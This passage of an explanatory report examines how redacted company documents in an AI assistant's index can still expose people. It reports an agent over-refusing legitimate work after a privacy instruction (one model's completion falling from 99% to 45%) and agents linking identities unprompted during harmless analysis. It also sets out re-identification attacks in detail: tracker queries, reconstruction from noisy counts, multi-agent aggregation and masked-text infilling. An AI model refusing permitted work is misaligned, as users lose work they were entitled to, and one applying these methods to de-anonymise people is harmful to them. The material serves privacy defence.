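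Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen people on IMDb. Two of these people had a very strong match, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. One of the matched Netflix records contained ratings that suggested the person's politics and religion, which the public ratings had not revealed. Narayanan and Shmatikov had no way to confirm the matches. They point out that a conversation with a colleague about films could supply enough information for an attack.

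Location also narrows a list quickly. *Unique in the Crowd* (Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people, which showed the nearest antenna and the hour of each call or text. *De-identification Protocols* (Cavoukian and El Emam, 2014) reports that four random points from these records were enough to single out 95% of the people, and 11 were enough for everyone. *No silver bullet* (Narayanan and Felten, 2014) adds that two points were enough for more than half, and that those two are likely to be home and work.

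A larger population does not protect people much. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* extrapolates from about a million people to 20 million and estimates that four points would still single out at least 73% of them, and five points at least 90%. The company's shift rotas are similar location data. If they use consistent pseudonyms, a colleague who remembers a few of the team leader's shifts may be able to identify the team leader's row.

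Netflix had told the public that subscribers could not reliably find even their own records, partly because it had released only a sample. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) tested this kind of defence. Its statistical model estimates how likely a match in an incomplete dataset is to be the right person. The model is based on a copula, which describes how common each value is separately from how values go together, so it can handle correlated details. In tests on 210 populations, it scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at telling unique people from others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model estimates that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of people in the United States in any dataset.

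### k-anonymity and l-diversity

A standard rule for avoiding small groups in published tables is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a table to appear in at least k records. To meet it, publishers make values less exact, for example by giving a birth year instead of a full birth date, or drop the rare records. Golle's figures show why this can work well when a table has only a few columns.

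Suppose the company published this invented table of absences.

| Site | Job | Reason for absence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold store | Team leader | Alcohol dependence |
| Cold store | Team leader | Alcohol dependence |
| Cold store | Team leader | Alcohol dependence |
| Packing hall | Team leader | Back injury |
| Packing hall | Team leader | Depression |
| Packing hall | Team leader | Surgery |

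The table is 3-anonymous, because three records share each combination of site and job. It still allows attribute disclosure, since all three cold-store diagnoses are the same. A second rule, l-diversity, addresses this by requiring at least l different values of the sensitive column in every group. The packing-hall group has three values, but the cold-store group has only one. The publisher could merge the two sites into "warehouses", which would produce one group of six with four different values. Even then, half the group has alcohol dependence, so a reader who guessed that diagnosis for someone they knew was in the table would be right half the time.

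Both rules require the publisher to decide in advance which columns outsiders might know and which are secret. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that nobody can do this for data such as film ratings, because any value an attacker knows can be used to identify the person it describes. Keeping only common values does not work either, because much of each record is uncommon. In the Netflix data, 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most rated.

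### Counting in ordinary writing

Documents have no columns, so the details they contain vary from one note to the next. Passage A gives a site, a job and an absence, but the next note might mention a forklift accident, a twin sister or a transfer from another company. Any phrase can be a quasi-identifier if a reader knows whom it describes.

*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) applies the rule word by word to hospital reports used to train a language model. It treats a word that appears in only one patient's reports as an indirect identifier and stops the model from memorizing it. This resembles k-anonymity with k = 2, and raising k protects more words. Counting single words would miss the problem in passage A, though. "Team leader", "cold-store" and "launch" probably each appear in documents about many people, so the method would not protect them, even though the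 three details together fit three people.

Zheng and colleagues estimate the size of the whole group instead. In their method, BRANCH, a language model picks out the personal details in a text, orders them so they are easy to estimate, and identifies which ones depend on which. It then turns each detail into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers, and answers it from its knowledge of population statistics. Ordinary code multiplies the answers by the population. Because each question accounts for related details, the method avoids the multiplication error described earlier.

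The researchers tested it on Reddit posts and ChatGPT conversations for which annotators had worked out the group sizes by hand. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, the estimate was within a factor of five of the annotators' figure for 73% of texts, compared with 59% when the same model simply reasoned step by step. For one text that fitted a single person, the step-by-step approach estimated a group of 2.5 million.

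Repeating an estimate helps show whether to trust it. In a test with GPT-4o on the Reddit posts, 86% of estimates were within the range when repeated runs agreed closely, compared with 49% when they varied a lot. Current models would probably do better. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) points out that the method takes only text and returns a single number, so software that rewrites text can use that number as a target.

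The company has an advantage over a Reddit user because it has records of its own population. A language model can list the details in each passage, and the company can use its staff directory, rotas and project lists to count how many people they fit. Some details, such as "the one who fell off the loading dock", match no database field, although everyone at the site may know who it was. A person should therefore review any passage with a detail that the company cannot count.

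If the company flagged every group smaller than ten, it would catch passage A, which fits three people. Deleting the phrase about the spring launch would raise the count to 60, but the shift planner would lose the return date. Deleting the diagnosis would be better, since it is the harmful detail and the planner does not need it. The check covers one passage at a time, so it counts three people for passage A even though adding passage B narrows them to one.

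### Unique people and found people

A count of one does not mean that anybody has found the person. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones (2015) separates three claims that people often confuse: that a record is unique in the data, that only one person in the whole population fits it, and that someone can attach the right name to it. Passage A would be unique in the data if the index held only one health note about a cold-store team leader. Zheng and colleagues similarly explain that an estimate of one means a friend or someone else who knows the author could recognise them from those details, but most strangers online could not.

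The Personal Genome Project, which publishes volunteers' genetic and medical information, provides a test of the third claim. Researchers named 241 (42%) of the 579 profiles that had a birth date, sex and ZIP code, according to Cavoukian and El Emam. In some cases this was easy, because 103 profiles had names in the attached documents. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* gives the accuracy of the names as 84–97%. The share named was well below the 63% of people who are unique by Golle's count, partly because public lists do not include everyone.

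People have long disputed whether de-identification works, and much of the dispute is about this gap. El Emam and colleagues found 14 published attacks that had re-identified real people. On average the attackers identified 26% of the records, with a margin of error from about 5% to 48%. But in 12 of the 14 cases the data holder had not followed any recognised standard. Only one of the other two involved health data. In that case the data holder had removed the 18 kinds of identifier listed in US rules, and the attackers correctly identified two of 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to settle how well de-identification works. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later disclosed that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company whose software de-identifies data.

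Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF argued in *Setting the Record Straight* (2014) that commentators had greatly exaggerated the risk from properly de-identified data, and that the resulting distrust could keep useful data from researchers. Narayanan and Felten replied that there was no evidence that de-identification could withstand a determined attacker.

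Part of the disagreement is about what to divide by. Sweeney correctly matched 35 of 81 news stories about people in hospital to records in Washington State's hospital data, which had no names, so she found 43% of the people she looked for. Cavoukian and El Emam divided the 35 by all of the roughly 600,000 records and got 0.0058%. Cavoukian and Castro likewise divided Narayanan and Shmatikov's two matches between IMDb and Netflix by 480,189 Netflix subscribers, although Narayanan and Shmatikov had looked for only a few dozen people. Dividing by the whole dataset shows how much of it one attack exposed. A team leader with a curious colleague needs the share of searches that succeeded, since the colleague is looking for one person.

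The two sides also have different attackers in mind. Narayanan and Felten argue that Cavoukian and Castro mainly consider attackers who rely on free public data, and mostly ignore spouses, friends and nosy neighbours. Cavoukian and Castro had argued that if two people share a birth date, sex and ZIP code, an attacker has only a 50% chance of picking the right one. Narayanan and Felten answered that the rest of the record can show which person it describes, for example if it mentions an illness with visible symptoms. Similarly, a colleague who knows that one of the three absent team leaders is on parental leave has only two candidates left for passage A.

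Estimates of the risk depend heavily on assumptions about what an attacker knows. El Emam's team prepared insurance claims data for the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict hospital stays, and put the chance of re-identifying a person at 0.84%. The organisers hired Narayanan to attack the data before its release. He assumed that the attacker knew the year of each hospital visit and got a figure of up to 12.5%. He and Felten regard any such estimate as a weak lower bound. El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, object that the higher figure requires an attacker who knows seven of a patient's diagnosis codes, which few patients know about themselves. They add that Narayanan did not identify anyone, and that zero risk is impossible, so data holders need estimates to decide what to share.

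Barth-Jones has suggested, in a column summarised by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the answer depends on what "working" means, since door locks and seatbelts are worth having even though they do not give absolute guarantees. This is a reasonable defence of redaction as protection against strangers, and the drop from 63.3% to 0.2% in Golle's table supports it. The company's situation is closer to the one that worries Narayanan and Felten, because its documents contain many details about each person and the likely reader is a colleague who already knows some of them. Cavoukian and El Emam also relied on the time, money and expertise that re-identification takes, but that argument has weakened now that language models have repeated the Netflix and AOL attacks.

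Neither side had much evidence about ordinary writing. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that none of the six attacks on health data in El Emam's review involved clinical text. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* searched for studies published up to November 2024 and still focused on tabular data. The 0.013% figure therefore gives the company little reassurance about its occupational-health notes, where a colleague may be able to recognise someone from a sentence that no rule lists as an identifier.

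## Why pieces that are safe one by one can be unsafe together

If passage A fits three people, adding passage B can narrow them to one. Statisticians and database researchers have studied such combinations since the 1970s, mostly for databases that return counts, totals and averages. They proved how much these results can reveal when combined and found that several obvious remedies fail.

### An aim that no useful release can meet

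In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Many organisations would want the same from a redacted index, so that a colleague who searched it would learn nothing new about the cold-store team leader.

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that no useful database can guarantee that readers will learn nothing about a person that they couldn't have learned without it, because of what they may already know. Her example is a database that publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose exact heights are secret, and someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person learns little from the remark alone, but can combine it with the database to work out her exact height. This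 works even if she is not in the database, so deleting her record would not protect her.

Text can cause the same problem. Suppose a colleague has heard that the team leader is away for the same reason as the driver in last year's safety bulletin. A redacted copy of the bulletin that still gives the driver's diagnosis would also reveal the team leader's to that colleague, without mentioning the team leader.

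These examples depend on someone having heard the right remark. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, gave a fuller proof that such a remark exists for any useful release, meaning one from which readers can learn things they could not have guessed. The proof starts with a list of yes-or-no questions that the release answers. The answers form a string of ones and zeros, w. Dwork and Naor measure how hard w is to guess by its min-entropy, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the most likely value of w. With 20 bits of min-entropy, the best guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

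Now take a secret y about someone in the data, ℓ bits long. Someone who knows the data can use a standard procedure, called a randomness extractor, to turn w into a string r that is also ℓ bits long and looks random. The procedure needs a random starting value s, which can be public. The remark then consists of s and

z = y ⊕ r,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If r is 1011 and the secret y is 0110, then z is 1101.

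To anyone without the release, z looks like random bits, because r could be anything. The one-time pad, a method of encrypting messages, works the same way. A reader who has the release knows w, can calculate r from w and s, and recovers the secret as z ⊕ r, in this case 1101 ⊕ 1011 = 0110. The remark and the release reveal the secret together, but neither does alone.

The proof has conditions. The min-entropy of w must be a little more than three times the length of the secret, the data must contain a secret of that length, and the release alone must not already give it away. Under these conditions, the reader with the release is more likely to find the secret than the reader without it, by at least

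1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^(−ℓ)).

Here γ is the chance that the data holds no secret of the right length, μ is the chance of finding the secret from the release alone, and ε measures how far r is from truly random. All three can be tiny, so the gap can be close to 1. Small errors in the release do not protect the secret, because a "fuzzy" extractor can recover the same r from a slightly wrong copy of w.

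An encrypted message can meet a standard much like Dalenius's because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A database has no key that separates the person it is meant to inform from the person trying to learn a secret. They may be the same person, and even if they aren't, they get the same answers.

In practice, nobody in the company is likely to have a string of scrambled bits about a colleague. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived" and warn against concluding that people should give up on limiting disclosure. The proof rules out a promise that a release will never help anyone learn a secret, whatever they already know, but it does not estimate how often a release will help someone do so. Dwork responded with a weaker promise, differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the output. Dalenius had also come to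 treat disclosure as a matter of degree. According to *Data Swapping*, a review of a method he developed with Steven Reiss, the two defined disclosure in terms of probabilities.

### Subtracting one total from another

A more practical attack needs only two ordinary questions. Suppose the company's payroll system never shows an individual's salary and gives totals only for groups of at least ten people. A user asks for the total salary of the company's unit heads, then for the total salary of the male unit heads. The groups have twelve and eleven people, so the system returns both totals, 960,000 and 875,000. The difference, 85,000, is the salary of the only female unit head.

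Both answers followed the rule, and neither contained her salary. The user did not need to know in advance that there was only one woman, because the system would have given the number of unit heads and the number who were men. Denning and Schlorer write in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that this happens because every statistic retains small traces of the records behind it, so enough related statistics can expose a single person.

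Raising the minimum from ten to twelve would block the question about the eleven men, but the user can get around this by adding the same people to both groups. The user asks for the total pay of the unit heads and everyone at the cold store, then for the total pay of the male unit heads and everyone at the cold store. Each group now has about 600 people. As long as the woman does not work at the cold store, the difference is still her pay, 85,000.

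### Trackers

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that much stricter limits fail too. A tracker is a description of a group that the database will answer questions about, and those answers help the user calculate one that the database would refuse to give. The subtraction above uses the simplest kind, which Jan Schlörer had found earlier. It works on one person at a time, and the user must already know enough to single that person out.

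A general tracker can reveal information about anyone in the company. Suppose the company now refuses to give totals for any group of fewer than 1,000 people. It also has to refuse groups of more than 11,000, because otherwise a user could subtract a large group's total from the company total to get the total for the few people left out. The user picks a detail that splits the workforce into two large groups, such as whether people joined before 2020, and asks four questions.

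| Group | People | Total pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joined before 2020 | 5,000 | 200,000,000 |
| Joined in 2020 or later | 7,000 | 280,000,000 |
| Joined before 2020, or is a female unit head | 5,001 | 200,085,000 |
| Joined in 2020 or later, or is a female unit head | 7,000 | 280,000,000 |

The first two totals add up to 480,000,000 and the last two to 480,085,000. The woman is in one of the two halves already, so adding her to both counts her exactly one extra time, and the difference is again 85,000. If C is the small group, T is the tracker and q is the total for a group, the calculation is

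q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

The same four questions work for any other employee, with a different C.

If k is the size of the smallest group the database answers for and n is the number of people in the database, the tracker must cover between 2k and n − 2k people, which here is between 2,000 and 10,000. Such a tracker can exist for any minimum up to a quarter of the workforce, or 3,000 people. Denning and colleagues also describe a method with two overlapping groups that can work for minimums up to a third, or 4,000. With a minimum of 4,000, the payroll system could answer only for groups of 4,000 to 8,000 people, which would make it useless to most managers.

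Finding a tracker is usually easy. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if the number of records, n, is at least four times the minimum group size, k, and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds. If k is ten, that means 21 kinds of employee, and a company of 12,000 has far more. They also cite a result by Schlörer that, when all values of each detail are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups work as trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. They had no thorough study of real databases to confirm this.

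The attack can leave some uncertainty. In an example with a made-up university department, the user knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science, and two people fit that description. The tracker reveals that one of them earns $15,000, but not which one. Passage A on its own is protected in the same way.

Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group a user chooses. They doubted that limiting the kinds of question would help, because users can build complicated questions from simple ones. They also considered having the database sort people into fixed blocks and answer only for whole blocks, so that a user could at best isolate a block. Another option was to give approximate answers by altering the data, altering the answers or using random samples.

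### Rebuilding records from approximate answers

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied how approximate the answers must be. They imagined a database in which each person has one yes-or-no secret and users can ask how many people in any group they choose have a "yes".

If the answers are exact, a few questions are enough to reveal a fact about one person. Suppose three cold-store team leaders are absent, and someone asks how many in each pair had treatment for alcohol dependence. The count is one for the first and second, one for the first and third, and zero for the second and third. The first leader must be the one who had treatment, though no question was about that leader alone.

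If the answers contain errors, the user asks many more questions about randomly chosen groups. A program then looks for a list of yes-or-no values that fits all the answers, allowing for the errors. If the errors are small enough, any list that fits must be nearly right, because a list with many mistakes would contradict some of the answers.

Dinur and Nissim proved that this works when the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people. The user has to ask somewhat more questions than there are people, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation. For 12,000 staff the square root is about 110, so counts that are off by two or three would probably not protect anyone. But the proof concerns what happens as databases grow, so it does not give an exact safe error for a company of this size.

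Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004) concludes that unless users can ask far fewer questions than there are records, the answers need so much error that the database becomes almost useless. They thought such a limit was becoming realistic because databases were growing so large. It is less realistic for a company's payroll system now that an AI agent can ask the questions. At one question every seven seconds, an agent could ask about 12,000 a day. The limit would also have to cover all users together, since colleagues can share answers.

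The attack reveals almost nothing until the user has asked roughly as many questions as there are people, and then it reveals most of the secrets at once. A security team that judged the danger by what had leaked so far would notice too late.

### Keeping track of earlier questions

Ordinary access control does not stop any of these attacks, since the user is allowed to ask each question. David Dobkin, Anita Jones and Richard Lipton pointed out in *Secure Databases* (1979) that such mechanisms keep no history of what they have already given out. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning therefore treat inference control, their term for protection against deduction, as separate from control over who may read what.

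With query auditing, a database logs the questions it has answered and refuses a new one if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would expose someone. At the company, a database that had already given the total for the twelve unit heads would refuse to give the total for the eleven men. The log would have to cover all users together, because otherwise two colleagues could each ask one question and combine the answers. As a result, one user's questions could block another's.

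A refusal can reveal the answer. *Query Auditing*, a university lecture, includes an example by Nissim that combines a total with a maximum. Suppose the company's ten depot managers earn 600,000 together, and a user who knows this asks for the highest salary among them. If the highest salary is 60,000, all ten must earn exactly 60,000, so the auditor refuses. If it is higher, the user cannot tell what any particular manager earns, so the auditor answers. A user who understands this rule can conclude from a refusal that every manager earns 60,000.

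The leak happens because the auditor looked at the true salaries before deciding. A simulatable auditor decides using only the earlier questions and answers and the new question. It considers every set of salaries that fits what the user already knows, and refuses if the answer would expose someone in any of them. Here, all ten managers could earn 60,000, and giving the highest salary would then expose them, so the auditor refuses whatever the managers really earn. The user could have predicted this refusal, so they learn nothing from it.

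But the auditor also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless. One version of the method reduces this problem by counting an answer as a breach only if it noticeably changes the odds that someone's salary falls in some narrow range. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes another auditor that avoids the leak, for questions that mix totals, maximums, minimums and deviations.

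Refusing to give the total for the eleven men does not have this problem. Any answer would expose the woman's salary, so the auditor would refuse no matter how much she earned.

### Secrets in databases with several levels

Military and government databases often give each item a secrecy level, and users see only the items at or below their own level. Researchers identified two ways this can fail even when the software works correctly.

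In the inference problem, someone deduces a secret item from items they are allowed to see. Suppose a company treats individual salaries as confidential, but every employee can see colleagues' pay grades in the directory and the salary for each grade on the intranet. Any employee can work out a colleague's salary. The usual remedy is to restrict one of the two items, but somebody has to notice the connection first.

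In the aggregation problem, a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. One phone extension is harmless, but a full directory of 12,000 people, with their teams and managers, would help a competitor recruit a whole department. No single entry is the secret, so raising the classification level of one entry would not protect the directory.

US law on secret documents recognises that items that are safe individually can be unsafe together. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the president's order on classified information, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items, but only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that the individual items do not reveal and that would itself qualify as secret. To qualify, the information must belong to a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and an authorised official must be able to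 identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

If the new relationship were the only test, passages A, B and C would be a sensitive compilation, because together they link a name to treatment for alcohol dependence and none of them does so individually. A company could adopt a similar rule for its own secrets, but the rule would be hard to apply to an AI assistant. An official can review a compiled report before anyone distributes it, but an assistant puts together a new compilation for each question, and normally nobody reviews it.

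Cutting documents into passages can also lose the classification. The order requires each classified document to show which of its portions are classified and which are not. If a report is secret only as a compilation, all its portions may be marked unclassified. An index that stored each portion separately, with only its own marking, would not show that the report was secret.

### How much applies to redacted text

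Most of these results concern numbers, but a redacted index returns passages of text. Dwork's impossibility argument still formally applies because it does not depend on numbers. Dwork and Naor define a release broadly enough to include a "sanitized" copy of the data with names, birth dates and social security numbers removed. The argument also requires the release to be useful, which the index is if employees can learn enough from it that they could not have guessed. In that case, the company cannot promise that its index will never help anyone learn a secret, even if the redaction is perfect.

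The subtraction and tracker attacks need exact totals for groups the user chooses. A search that returns a handful of passages does not provide them, and a language model that counts people in those passages may miss some. The attacks apply in full if the assistant can also query the payroll database or run calculations on a spreadsheet. The company then has to protect the numbers separately, because redacting the documents leaves them unchanged.

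Comparing texts can reveal information much as subtracting totals does, though no theorem covers it. Suppose a directory lists all 60 team leaders at the cold store and this week's rota on the noticeboard lists 57. The three missing names are the candidates for the person in passage A. Neither list mentions absence or illness, and comparing them requires no database totals.

Dinur and Nissim's result does not apply precisely to text. Their proof assumes a fixed list of yes-or-no secrets and answers whose errors can be measured. A passage has no error of that kind, and no one can predict how many searches it would take to reveal a secret, since one may be enough or thousands may fail. Limiting the number of searches is probably still sensible, but the company cannot use the theorem to choose the limit.

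Auditing works only partly for text. An auditor can calculate exactly what earlier answers imply when those answers are totals, but for text it would have to anticipate everything a reader could conclude from all the passages released so far, including by combining them with facts outside the index. A language model could try to do this, but nobody could prove that it had found every conclusion.

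The lesson about refusals also applies to text, because it does not depend on the kind of answer. Suppose the assistant replies "I can't share that" when it finds a health note and "I found nothing" when it does not. A colleague who asks about a particular team leader then learns whether a note exists. The company can avoid this by having the assistant decline all questions about a named colleague's health before it searches, with the same wording each time. The refusal then depends only on the question, so it does not reveal whether a note exists.

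## How an AI assistant joins redacted passages from its own index

Suppose a shift planner with no interest in anyone's health asks the company's assistant, "When is the cold-store team leader back, and who is covering until then?" A single search would probably stop at passage A, but an agent may continue as follows.

| Search | What comes back | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold-store team leader, return, cover | Passage A (health note) | A team leader is away until after the spring launch, and why |
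| Spring launch date | The launch plan and passage B (minutes) | The date, and a deputy who runs the labelling project until then |
| Head of the labelling project | Passage C (newsletter) | A name |
| That name | The staff directory | The person is a team leader at the cold store |

Each search helps answer the question. The health note contains no date, so the agent looks up the launch. The minutes mention a deputy in charge until that launch, which appears to be the cover the planner asked about. The newsletter shows whom the deputy is standing in for. The reply might include the leader's name, the return date and, if the model repeats details from the health note, the reason for the absence.

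The link between passages A and B is only a guess, because a deputy can run a project for many reasons. The directory makes the link much stronger. Only 60 of the 12,000 staff are cold-store team leaders, so a randomly chosen employee has a 0.5% chance of being one. Project heads are more likely than most staff to be team leaders, so the true chance of a coincidence is higher, but probably still small.

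### Why search finds the matching passages

Before the company had an index, health notes, project minutes and newsletters sat in different folders, and few employees opened all three. The index combines them, and two passages about the spring launch have similar embeddings whichever department wrote them. Redaction leaves the phrase "spring launch" in place because it identifies nobody, and removing it everywhere would damage hundreds of harmless documents.

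The detail that links two passages can be even more ordinary. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 test questions for research agents. Nearly all are chains in which the agent needs one answer to ask the next question. Most chains mix company documents with web pages, but 207 use only company documents. In one example, the agent finds that a fictional retailer's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020, then uses that figure to find another document that contains it. No redaction tool would treat a bare percentage as an identifier. Even Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 48.7% on these tasks without special training.

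Redaction makes searching somewhat harder. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), Charpentier and Lison explain that they had to train their own search model because ordinary ones rely heavily on names and so do poorly on masked text. A company's assistant normally uses an ordinary search model, so it will sometimes miss a connection between passages, though an agent can try several wordings of a search.

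### What pseudonyms and graphs add

If the same pseudonym, such as PERSON_17, appeared in both the health note and the project minutes, the agent would not need to guess that the two absences belong to the same person.

Replacing names can preserve the relationships between them as well as their consistency. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs*, trained small models to replace sensitive words after the search, before an outside language model receives them. If "John" becomes "Mike", then "John Jordan" becomes "Mike Cruz", and if Saudi Arabia becomes Qatar, Riyadh becomes Doha. The outside model can still reason about who did what. The software then restores the real names in the answer, so they are hidden from the model's host but not from the colleague who asked. The best of the three models hid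 77.8% of the sensitive entities. The software makes a new replacement table for each question, so an alias does not have to follow a person through the whole index the way PERSON_17 does.

Some assistants also build a graph from the documents. They extract people, places and projects, store the relationships between them as links, such as "deputy, runs, labelling project", and follow those links to answer questions. In the company's graph, the spring launch could be linked to both the absent team leader and the labelling project, so the path from the diagnosis to the name would exist before anyone asked a question.

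*Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) treats the existence of a link between two entities as private, regardless of what the link describes. It cites studies in which attackers rebuilt graphs of these links just by asking questions and reading the answers. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that graph systems may leak less of the original text than ordinary RAG but are much more vulnerable to the extraction of entities and relationships. That trade-off is bad for the team leader, whose secret is a relationship between a person and a diagnosis.

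### Splitting the facts between assistants

The company could give the health notes to one assistant and the project minutes to another. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested how well this works in 119 invented scenarios where several AI agents each held a table that was harmless on its own. In one example, the tables covered customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. Together they revealed that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one.

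An attacking model questioned the agents one at a time, and each agent could answer or refuse. The researchers also ran harmless tasks that required combining tables in the same way, to see whether the agents refused too often. They gave the attacker a correct plan of which agents to ask and what to ask for, so the results approximate the worst case. A curious colleague would have to work out this plan, although an agent that searches by meaning can do much of this for them.

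The defences differed in what the agents could take into account:

- With plain reasoning, an agent thought step by step about its own table and the question.
- With a list and history, it also had a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions.
- With intent modelling, which Patil and colleagues call a theory-of-mind defence, it also estimated what the questioner already knew and might do with the answer.
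- With a shared vote, the agents pooled their records of the conversation, and a single vote to refuse blocked the answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B: secrets protected / harmless tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| List and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Intent modelling | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
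| Shared vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Plain reasoning protected only about a third of the secrets with the two weaker models. Intent modelling protected most of them but lowered those models' completion rate on harmless tasks by 12 to 13 percentage points. The shared vote protected nearly as many secrets as intent modelling and completed slightly more harmless tasks than plain reasoning. The best combination in the study, Gemini with a shared vote, both protected the secret and completed the matching harmless task in only 61.8% of pairs.

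GPT-5 did well with just the list and the history, so newer models may need simpler defences. But every defence except plain reasoning depended on the list of sensitive combinations, and someone at the company would have to foresee that a launch, a deputy and a newsletter together reveal a diagnosis. A single assistant with the whole index is also less protected than these agents, because no second agent can refuse to hand over the missing piece. *Agents That Know Too Much* describes this kind of combination as the outcome least addressed by controls on individual steps.

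### Restoring the masked words

An assistant can also use other documents to work out the redacted words. Charpentier and Lison tested this on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had marked the identifying details by hand. For each masked detail, search software picked the ten most useful passages from a collection of background documents, and Qwen3-4B guessed the missing words. Each guess went into the text before the model made the next one, so a restored place or date could help it guess a name. Working through the details in several orders and taking a weighted vote on the guesses gave the best results.

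| Background documents | All details recovered exactly | Direct identifiers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal summaries, reports and invented articles about the cases | 15.3% | 6.6% |
| The same, plus the original judgments | 57.2% | 81.5% |

General background helped little with names, even though it included summaries of the same cases. Adding the originals made a large difference. These judgments are public, so some may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the figures in both rows.

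The second row shows the danger of leaving one unredacted copy, such as an email attachment, in a company's index. The copy's wording is almost the same as the redacted version's, so a search that finds one will probably find both, and the assistant can read the name. The 57.2% figure is probably too low for this situation, because it comes from a model with 4 billion parameters and counts only exact matches. Before relying on redaction, the company could search its index for distinctive sentences from each sensitive note to check for other copies.

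Unredacted documents about a person can help a model recover redacted details even when the original document is gone. In an earlier paper, *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025), Charpentier and Lison used 298 invented clinical notes about 85 patients. With structured patient records as background, their better model recovered 18.9% of the masked details, about the same as with no background. It recovered 42.3% when given unredacted copies of all the other notes, and 90.9% when given the original note as well. If the company redacted this year's occupational-health notes but not last year's, the old notes could help restore the details removed from the new ones.

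An attacker who recovers redacted details may still be unable to name the person. For the court judgments, Charpentier and Lison had software rank the 127 possible names and counted a success if the right one was in the top ten. The software succeeded for 28.3% of judgments with the masked text alone, 29.1% after the better restoring model had filled in the gaps using everything except the original, and 61.4% when that model also had the original. They conclude that naming someone remains hard unless the attacker has the original text or a short list of candidates. A colleague of the team leader has such a list, because passage A fits only three people.

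### Linking people during ordinary analysis

The planner's question shows how an assistant can identify someone without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. For their benchmark, InferLink, they wrote 60 pairs of small tables, each pair with one anonymised table and one that included identities. Each table had ten records and nine columns, and only one person appeared in both. The two tables shared five columns, two of which held rare values that could identify that person, such as an unusual number of refunds.

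The agent received each pair of tables three times, with a different request each time. The harmless request might be to check whether customers who write reviews spend more. Another was to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third was to find a particular customer's anonymous record. A case counted as a link if the agent identified the right person at any point.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
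| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 linked the person in about three quarters of the harmless tasks, while GPT-5 rarely did. The design may partly explain Claude's rate, since the tasks required both tables and comparing them is a natural first step. With ten records in each table, the overlap is also much easier to spot than it would be among 12,000 staff. Still, the company's analysts will ask similar questions. If someone asks whether long absences delay projects, the assistant has to match absences with projects, and the labelling project may appear in the answer next to the health note.

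An instruction to protect privacy reduced linking in the harmless tasks to between 0% and 7%, but the share of those tasks that the agents completed fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The drop was larger for some requests. When the user asked for a particular customer, Claude 4.5's completion score fell from 99% to 45% because it also refused legitimate work. A company could add such an instruction cheaply, but would need to check which legitimate tasks its model stops doing.

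### The Netflix and AOL attacks repeated

Ko and colleagues also repeated the attacks on the Netflix ratings and the AOL searches. For Netflix, they drew 1,000 subscribers at random, gave the agent a few ratings from one of them after altering the stars and shifting the dates by up to three weeks, and asked it to find that subscriber's record. The agent could write and run code but not search the web, and its instructions described the task only in general terms. They compared it with Narayanan and Shmatikov's hand-built method on the same data.

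| Ratings known | Hand-built method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
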